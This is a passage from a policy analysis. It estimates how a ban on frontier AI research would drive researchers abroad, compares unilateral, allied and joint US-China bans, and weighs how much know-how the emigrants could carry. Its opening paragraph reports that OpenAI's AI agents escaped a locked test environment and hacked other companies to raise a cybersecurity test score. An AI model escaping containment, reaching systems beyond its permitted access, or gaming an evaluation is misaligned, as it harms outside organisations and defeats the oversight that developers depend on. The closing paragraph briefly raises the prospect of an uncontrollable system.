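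Staff opinion may also depend on recent events. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this led OpenAI to pause its model training, and that even Sam Altman, its chief executive and a leading advocate of fast development, said the industry might have to pace itself. Researchers would probably resist a ban less if it followed a worse incident than if it passed in a year without a serious one.

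Staff support affects who leaves as well as how many. If cautious researchers stay and others go, the emigrants will on average care less about safety than those who stay. Opponents of a pause have predicted this without evidence. The letter makes their prediction somewhat more plausible, because it shows that staff hold strong views on limits and that many did not sign.

### One country, a group of allies, or the US and China together

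The share of emigrants who can continue the work depends on which countries adopt the ban. In the first scenario, 48 of the 1,000 researchers leave because of the ban, 24 for China and 24 for other countries. Suppose the United States acts alone and half of the second group go to countries with their own frontier programmes, such as Britain and France. Then 36 of the 48 can continue the work.

If those allies ban the work too, the 12 who would have gone to them lose their reason to go. Suppose three of them choose China instead and the rest stay at home or change subject. The number who can continue then falls to 27, all in China. An allied ban would therefore shut down foreign laboratories that might attract Americans and make it harder for companies to move teams abroad, but it would do little to stop researchers from going to China, the destination that worries opponents most.

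If the United States and China adopt a ban together, the 24 researchers who would have gone to China can't continue their work there. Suppose that six of them go to Britain, France or a Gulf state instead, joining the 12 who would already have gone to such countries. The total would be 18, half the 36 expected under a ban by the United States alone. These researchers would have to share a small part of the world's chips, and the governments of both large AI powers would want the host countries to stop them. One side could still secretly continue its research despite a joint ban. Experienced foreigners would be valuable to a secret project, but each one hired could expose it.

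| Who adopts the ban | Countries where emigrants can continue | People per 1,000 who do |
|---|---|---|
| The US alone | China, Britain, France, Gulf states | 36 |
| The US and its allies | China | 27 |
| The US and China | Britain, France, Gulf states | 18 |

These numbers depend on invented shares, and the differences between them matter less than whether China's own programme continues. If the United States banned AI research alone or with its allies, the researchers already working in China would also continue, and they far outnumber any likely group of emigrants. A joint ban that included China would stop them too.

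For this reason, much of the recent debate is more about whether China would also slow down than about emigration. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* argues that a country considering a pause needs to make a serious effort to get China to hold back too. Rhodium Group describes a similar view among supporters of strict export controls, who think the United States can safely slow its own development only if China does too. Parrack is more optimistic about slowing down, because the United States would keep its lead in chips. That argument works for a slower pace or a short pause, but under a permanent ban the United States would no longer use its chips to stay ahead in frontier AI, so China would eventually overtake it even if no researcher emigrated.

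### What a small outflow could be worth

The researchers a ban sent to China would probably speed up research there very little. Suppose that China's frontier laboratories also have about 5,000 technical staff and that 120 people join them, as in the first scenario, increasing the workforce by 2.4%. If output depends equally on people and chips, and the number of chips stays the same, Chinese research becomes about 1.2% faster, so a year's work takes about four days less. If only 1,000 people in China do comparable work, the same 120 arrivals shorten a year's work by about 20 days. In the high-response scenario, with 830 arrivals and a workforce of 5,000, a year's work takes about 27 days less.

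People who still worry about a small outflow can argue that the loss should be measured by the knowledge emigrants take with them rather than by their labour. A laboratory needs to learn a training method only once, and one person can teach it to hundreds of colleagues. American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months, according to Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. If part of that lead comes from methods that a few emigrants understand, those emigrants could save a Chinese laboratory months of work, which would be worth many times their own labour.

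AI know-how also seems to be concentrated in a few people. In the Hoover Institution's study of DeepSeek, the median member of the core group of 31 had about 1,200 citations, against 681 for all 356 authors. Those who had worked or studied in the United States averaged 4,108. Citations measure reputation more than practical skill, and a few famous papers can greatly raise an average, but the pattern suggests that a company like this depends on a small core. If 300 people are critical to frontier development in the United States and move at the same rates as everyone else, about seven would go to China in the first scenario and about 50 in the third. Seven people from the same team might be enough to rebuild its methods elsewhere.

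Yang Zhilin started Moonshot AI, which released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire calls it "likely the most capable Chinese model." Yang's departure may have mattered more than those of the other nine people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China combined. An average over 1,000 researchers can't represent someone like him.

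The best answer to this argument is that emigrants can pass on only what they know when they leave. If American laboratories stop frontier work, they stop discovering new methods, so the knowledge China could gain from them stops growing. Even a perfect transfer could save Chinese laboratories at most their current lag of six to nine months. It would probably save less, because part of the American lead comes from having about seven times as many chips, and a method designed for a huge cluster may be of limited use on a much smaller one.

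Some of the knowledge would also reach China without a ban. In the first scenario, the ban adds about as many Chinese-origin researchers as would move there in three years without one. If seven critical people are enough to transfer the main methods, ordinary migration may already be transferring them. China also trains many more potential researchers than it could gain from abroad. It awarded about 1.7 million science and engineering bachelor's degrees in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. Someone like Yang might come from that group, as many of DeepSeek's staff did, without ever having worked in America.

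This answer depends on how much a few months matter. If progress is gradual, getting a new method half a year early gives a laboratory a temporary advantage. If full recursive self-improvement is close, a handful of emigrants who provide the same head start could bring forward the date when someone builds a system that nobody can control. But China would still reach that point some months later without them, so keeping every researcher at home would only delay the danger.
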